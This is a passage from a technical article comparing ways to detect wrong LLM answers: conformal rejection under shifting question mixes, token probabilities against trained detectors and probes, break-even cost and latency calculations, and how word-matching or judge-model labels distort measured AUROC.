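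If the operator knows how the mix of questions has changed, reweighting the held-out data can help. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives an example in which half of the held-out medical scans come from infants, but 95% of the patients the model is used on are adults. Each adult scan then gets 19 times the weight of an infant scan. After reweighting, 200 scans provide only about as much information as 110 ordinary ones.

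*Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining* (Zhou and Cheng, 2025) extends this idea to a model that keeps being trained on new subjects. The operator doesn't know the new mix of questions, so the method estimates it. It assigns each question to the subject with the most similar text, then corrects for the known error rates of this sorting. Suppose that 90% of medical questions and 20% of legal ones land in the medical group. If 550 of 1,000 new medical and legal questions land there, about 500 of the 1,000 are medical, because 0.9 × 500 + 0.2 × 500 = 550. The method then reweights or resamples the held-out questions to match the estimated mix.

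Training on a new subject can also make a model forget an old one, so Zhou and Cheng set the rejection threshold using the share of held-out questions that the current model can answer. The model rejects a question when its repeated answers disagree more than they normally do for questions it can answer.

Their guarantee is that a set of candidate answers contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Because the set may also contain several wrong candidates, this doesn't limit the error rate of a system that shows one answer. The guarantee also assumes that the kinds of questions within each subject stay the same, so reweighting can correct for a shift from medicine to law but not for a new kind of medical question.

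## Is a separate detector worth the cost of its labels?

Once deployed, a separate detector saves calls to the target model, but first someone has to grade many of the model's past answers. Choosing a threshold for any score may take a few hundred graded answers, but Xiao and colleagues trained their detectors on about 10,000 for each target model. If a score that needs no training ranks the answers equally well, the training labels are a waste of money.

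### Token probabilities against a trained predictor

Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, compared the two options on three small models. The free score was the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. Its rival was a logistic regression that read an embedding of the question and learned from 1,000 graded answers to MMLU-Pro exam questions. Nguyen tested both on just under 1,000 further MMLU-Pro questions per model, and on 500 TriviaQA questions, a kind the predictor had not met in training. The AUROC was:

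| Target model | MMLU-Pro, token probabilities | MMLU-Pro, trained predictor | TriviaQA, token probabilities | TriviaQA, trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.714 | 0.664 | 0.828 | 0.564 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.650 | 0.662 | 0.800 | 0.512 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.678 | 0.676 | 0.717 | 0.562 |

On familiar questions the two were about equal, and only Qwen's difference was statistically significant. On unfamiliar questions the trained predictor did little better than guessing. Nguyen's explanation is that it had learned which kinds of MMLU-Pro question are easy, which doesn't help with trivia, whereas token probabilities depend on how the model generates each answer. More labels didn't help much either, and the predictor's AUROC leveled off after 250 to 500 examples. Nguyen's summary that the predictor "never exceeds" the token-probability score is slightly too strong, since it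 had a lead of 0.012, effectively a tie, on Llama.

This is good evidence against paying for labels to train a question-only predictor, at least a simple one. It is much weaker evidence about detectors that also read the answer. Xiao and colleagues' detector, trained on MMLU, had an AUROC of 0.896 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.800 for token probabilities here, apparently with the same Llama model. The two papers graded answers differently, so these scores are only roughly comparable.

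The free score was also of limited use on the exam questions. Nguyen simulated a system that sends the questions the small models answer least confidently to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was right 78.7% of the time, while the small models averaged 35.8%. Sending 20% of the questions raised accuracy to 45.3%, compared with 44.4% if they had been chosen at random. Sending 60% raised it to 65.1%, compared with 61.5% at random.

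Many newer commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so customers who don't want to collect labels have to rely on the model's stated confidence, repeated sampling or another model's probabilities.

### The break-even number of questions

Against repeated sampling, the trade-off is a matter of arithmetic. Let $L$ be the cost of the labels and training, $k$ the number of extra answers that sampling requires per question, $g$ the cost of one answer and $d$ the cost of one pass through the detector. After $N$ questions, sampling has cost $Nkg$ and the detector $L + Nd$. The two are equal when

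$$N = \frac{L}{kg - d}.$$

Take some illustrative prices: $600 for labels and training, one cent per answer and a twentieth of a cent per detector pass. With nine extra answers, which makes ten in total, as in the self-disagreement baseline of Hamidieh and colleagues,

$$N = \frac{600}{9 \times 0.01 - 0.0005} = \frac{600}{0.0895} \approx 6{,}700.$$

A service that receives 1,000 questions a day recovers the cost of the labels in a week. A service that receives 50 a day needs more than four months, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

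The result is sensitive to every input except $d$:

| Change to the example | Break-even number of questions |
|---|---|
| None | 6,700 |
| Five extra answers instead of nine | 12,100 |
| Answers cost a tenth of a cent | 70,600 |
| Labels and training cost $25 | 280 |
| Labels and training cost $3,000 | 33,500 |

Nguyen reports that training the predictor for one model cost $25 and took about two hours. The cost was so low because benchmark questions come with reference answers. Questions from real users don't, so someone has to label the answers. A specialist who needs three minutes per answer and charges $60 an hour would cost $3,000 for 1,000 labels.

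Against token probabilities, the detector never breaks even on running costs. With no extra answers, $k$ is zero and the denominator is negative. In the example, the detector has cost $650 more after 100,000 questions, so it has to earn that back by letting fewer errors through. If it shows $\Delta$ fewer wrong answers per question at the same coverage, and each wrong answer does $e$ dollars of damage, the break-even point is

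$$N = \frac{L}{\Delta e - d}.$$

If each error costs $5, a detector that prevents one more error per 100 questions recovers the $600 after about 12,100 questions. If it prevents only one more per 1,000, recovering the $600 takes about 133,000 questions.

Like the detector, a probe on the model's activations adds no calls but needs labels, so most of $L$ cancels out when the two are compared. The remaining difference is the cost of running the detector, which is 50 cents per 1,000 questions in the example. An operator who runs an open-weight model will therefore usually do better with a probe, unless the model changes often and each new version needs a new probe.

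A question-only detector also saves the cost of generating answers that would be withheld. At 70% coverage and one cent per answer, it saves 0.3 cents per question, or 0.25 cents after subtracting the cost of running the detector. At that rate, recovering $600 takes 240,000 questions. Unless answers are expensive, these savings alone are a weak reason to replace a free score.

### Delay

Generating extra answers also takes time. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) timed 17 detector variants on Llama 3.2 3B in *OpenHalDet*. Scoring 100 answers took about 4.5 seconds with token probabilities or a simple probe, and about 11 seconds with stated confidence. Most of the methods that draw five extra answers took 434 to 453 seconds, or more than four seconds per question, and spent nearly all of that time generating the extra answers.

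The same formula can include the cost of waiting. Suppose sampling takes 4.3 seconds longer than a detector and the user is an employee whose time costs $18 an hour, or half a cent per second. The detector then saves another 2.15 cents per question. This lowers the break-even point from 6,700 to 5,400 questions in the main example and from 70,600 to 20,000 with the cheaper answers, so delay matters more when the model is cheap.

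An operator can avoid much of the delay by requesting all the samples at once. The user then waits only for the slowest sample and the comparison, but the bill stays the same.

Scores computed from the finished answer add a less obvious delay. Chatbots normally display text as they generate it, but a system that may withhold the answer has to finish generating it first. In Nguyen's test, this took 1.5 to 4.8 seconds, and only then was the token-probability score available. The question-only predictor took less than a millisecond and could run before generation. A middle option, asking the small model whether it was confident it could answer and reading the probability of "yes", took 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, but its AUROC on MMLU-Pro was only 0.56 to 0.64, even with retrieved facts.

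### Detectors compared on the same tasks

The figures so far come from different papers, so comparing them can be badly misleading. Belikova and Rykov show this with a single prediction of which part of a response is wrong. Its score ranges from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, entities or sentences and on the metric used with each. They conclude that scores from two benchmarks are comparable only if both benchmarks define, mark and score errors in the same way. They compared metrics and did not test detectors with different access to the model against each other.

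Li and colleagues did run such a comparison. They tested 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, which include trivia, summaries, math, code and the use of software tools. Every method judged the same answers with the same labels. Four of the target models went through the full set, with these average AUROCs:

| Method | Access | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
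| Stated confidence | Text | 0.580 | 0.638 | 0.595 | 0.618 |
| SelfCheckGPT, five extra answers | Text | 0.679 | 0.696 | 0.625 | 0.622 |
| Token probabilities | Grey-box | 0.664 | 0.732 | 0.648 | 0.686 |
| Model judges its own answer | Grey-box | 0.672 | 0.697 | 0.718 | 0.706 |
| Probe trained on labels | White-box | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.757 | 0.733 |

The trained probe beat token probabilities by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC, which suggests that labels help. But on multilingual reading questions with Llama 3.2 3B, token probabilities scored 0.79 and the probe 0.68. Access to the model's internals made little difference on its own, since the averages for the text-only, grey-box and white-box families were within 0.05 of one another on every model. Several white-box methods were close to chance.

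The table overstates the performance of the methods that need no labels. Li and colleagues used the test answers to choose the direction of the score for each method and dataset. If a score ranked wrong answers above right ones, they reversed it, so no AUROC falls below 0.5. An operator without labels can't know when to reverse a score.

The white-box method MIND trains on the model's hidden states without correctness labels, yet it averaged 0.753 over the four models, against 0.755 for the labeled probe. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) reimplemented MIND in *PARALLAX* and got much worse results, with an AUROC of 0.67 on HaluBench, a set of mixed questions, and 0.51 on RAGTruth, whose answers are based on retrieved documents. Until someone explains the difference, relying on MIND to replace labels would be risky.

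In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's main results, two probes trained on labels scored 0.91 on HaluBench with Llama 3.3 70B, while token probabilities scored 0.56 and SelfCheckGPT 0.54. This gap is probably weaker evidence for paying for labels than it appears. HaluBench and RAGTruth both supply answers that are already labeled, so Llama was probably reading text that other models had written. Its token probabilities would then measure how unexpected another model's answer was, rather than Llama's confidence in its own. This may also explain why the labeled probes scored only 0.46 to 0.47 on RAGTruth, whereas the same kind of probe scored 0.70 to 0.78 when Li and colleagues had each model write its own responses.

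Labels from one task also helped little on another. A probe trained on HaluBench had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.60 on the other five datasets in the study. An operator who handles several kinds of question may have to pay $L$ more than once.

Labeling errors in particular has some theoretical support. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that detecting hallucinations from correct examples alone is equivalent to identifying a language from examples of it, which is known to be very hard. Adding labeled errors makes reliable detection possible. The proof concerns what a detector can eventually learn from enough examples, so it doesn't help an operator decide whether to buy 1,000 labels.

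None of these comparisons includes a trained detector that reads the question and answer as text. The text-only methods in *OpenHalDet* are stated confidence and repeated sampling. The closest method to such a detector is the probe, which needs access to the model's internals.

### When the labels are wrong

All of this assumes the labels are right. Many studies have graded answers by comparing their words with a reference answer, often using ROUGE-L. This measure finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. It then takes the harmonic mean of that sequence's share of the answer and its share of the reference. A common rule marks an answer correct if the score is at least 0.3.

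Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". The shared word is one sixth of the answer and all of the reference, so the score is

$$\frac{2 \times \frac{1}{6} \times 1}{\frac{1}{6} + 1} \approx 0.29,$$

and the rule marks a correct answer as wrong. If the reference is "in December 1941" and the model writes "in December 1942", two of the three words match. The score is 0.67, and the wrong answer passes.

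Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, re-tested several detection methods with labels from a judge model, GPT-4o mini, in place of ROUGE-L. For Mistral 7B's answers to real search questions, the AUROC changed as follows:

| Method | Word-matching labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| EigenScore (compares hidden states across samples) | 0.873 | 0.669 |

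An operator using the word-matching labels would have concluded that token probabilities were as good as semantic entropy and skipped the extra sampling, but semantic entropy was far ahead under the better labels. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, though, the better labels barely lowered the AUROC of token probabilities, from 0.709 to 0.700, and on TriviaQA they raised it from 0.733 to 0.789.

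Three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers to test which labels were better. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge model's labels scored 0.72 against the human grades and ROUGE-L's scored 0.14. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both would probably score higher on an ordinary sample. Still, people accepted about a quarter of the answers that the judge model marked wrong.

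Length explains much of the inflation. Answers of more than 100 tokens almost always fell below the 0.3 cutoff, whether or not they were right, so any score that rises with length appeared to detect errors. EigenScore correlated at 0.89 with the length of Mistral's answers. In one experiment, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information, raised the measured AUROC from 0.85 to 0.96.

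Even with judge labels, length detected wrong answers surprisingly well, because wrong answers tended to be longer. When the prompt included a few example answers, the length of a single response had an average AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral, compared with 0.64 for token probabilities and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Length was weaker for Llama, at 0.67, compared with 0.78 for token probabilities and 0.77 for semantic entropy. Counting words costs nothing, so a separate detector isn't worth paying for unless it clearly outperforms length.

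Some benchmarks have a similar flaw in the examples themselves. In HaluEval, the correct and invented answers differ in wording, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that comparing word frequencies, without access to any model, gave an AUROC of 0.98. One of their probes scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but 0.62 when they had the model write its own answers to the same questions.

Judge models make mistakes too. Nguyen had two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade the same 100 answers, and they disagreed on 13%. If each errs independently and equally often, each is wrong about 7% of the time. Random mistakes of this kind pull every measured AUROC toward 0.5. When half the answers are right and a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong,

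$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (1 - 2\eta)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5).$$

If 7% of the labels are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.76, and a perfect detector would score 0.93. The detectors keep the same ranking, so comparisons between them are still fair.

Systematic mistakes by the judge are worse, especially for a trained detector. If the judge tends to accept confident phrasing, the detector can learn to do the same, which inflates its score on a test graded by the same judge. An untrained score gains this advantage only if it happens to share the judge's bias. In *OpenHalDet*, GPT-4o mini labeled both the training and the test answers, so part of the probe's lead of 0.05 to 0.11 could come from learning the judge's biases.

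Human labels are the natural check, but annotators also disagree, particularly about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov compared each annotator's markings with the majority of the others on 154 responses and found an average overlap of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match.

The safest way for an operator to spend the labeling budget is in stages, starting with a person grading a modest sample of real answers. That is enough to test the free scores, answer length and perhaps an existing detector. In *OpenHalDet*, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 on 154 answers had a 95% interval of 0.68 to 0.82. With 1,964 answers, the margin of error was less than 0.02 either way. A couple of hundred labels can therefore show that a score is nearly useless, but they can't show whether a detector's AUROC is 0.03 higher than that of token probabilities. If the decision depends on a gap that small,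 the operator can use the break-even formula to check whether the gap would be worth anything before paying for the labels needed to measure it.
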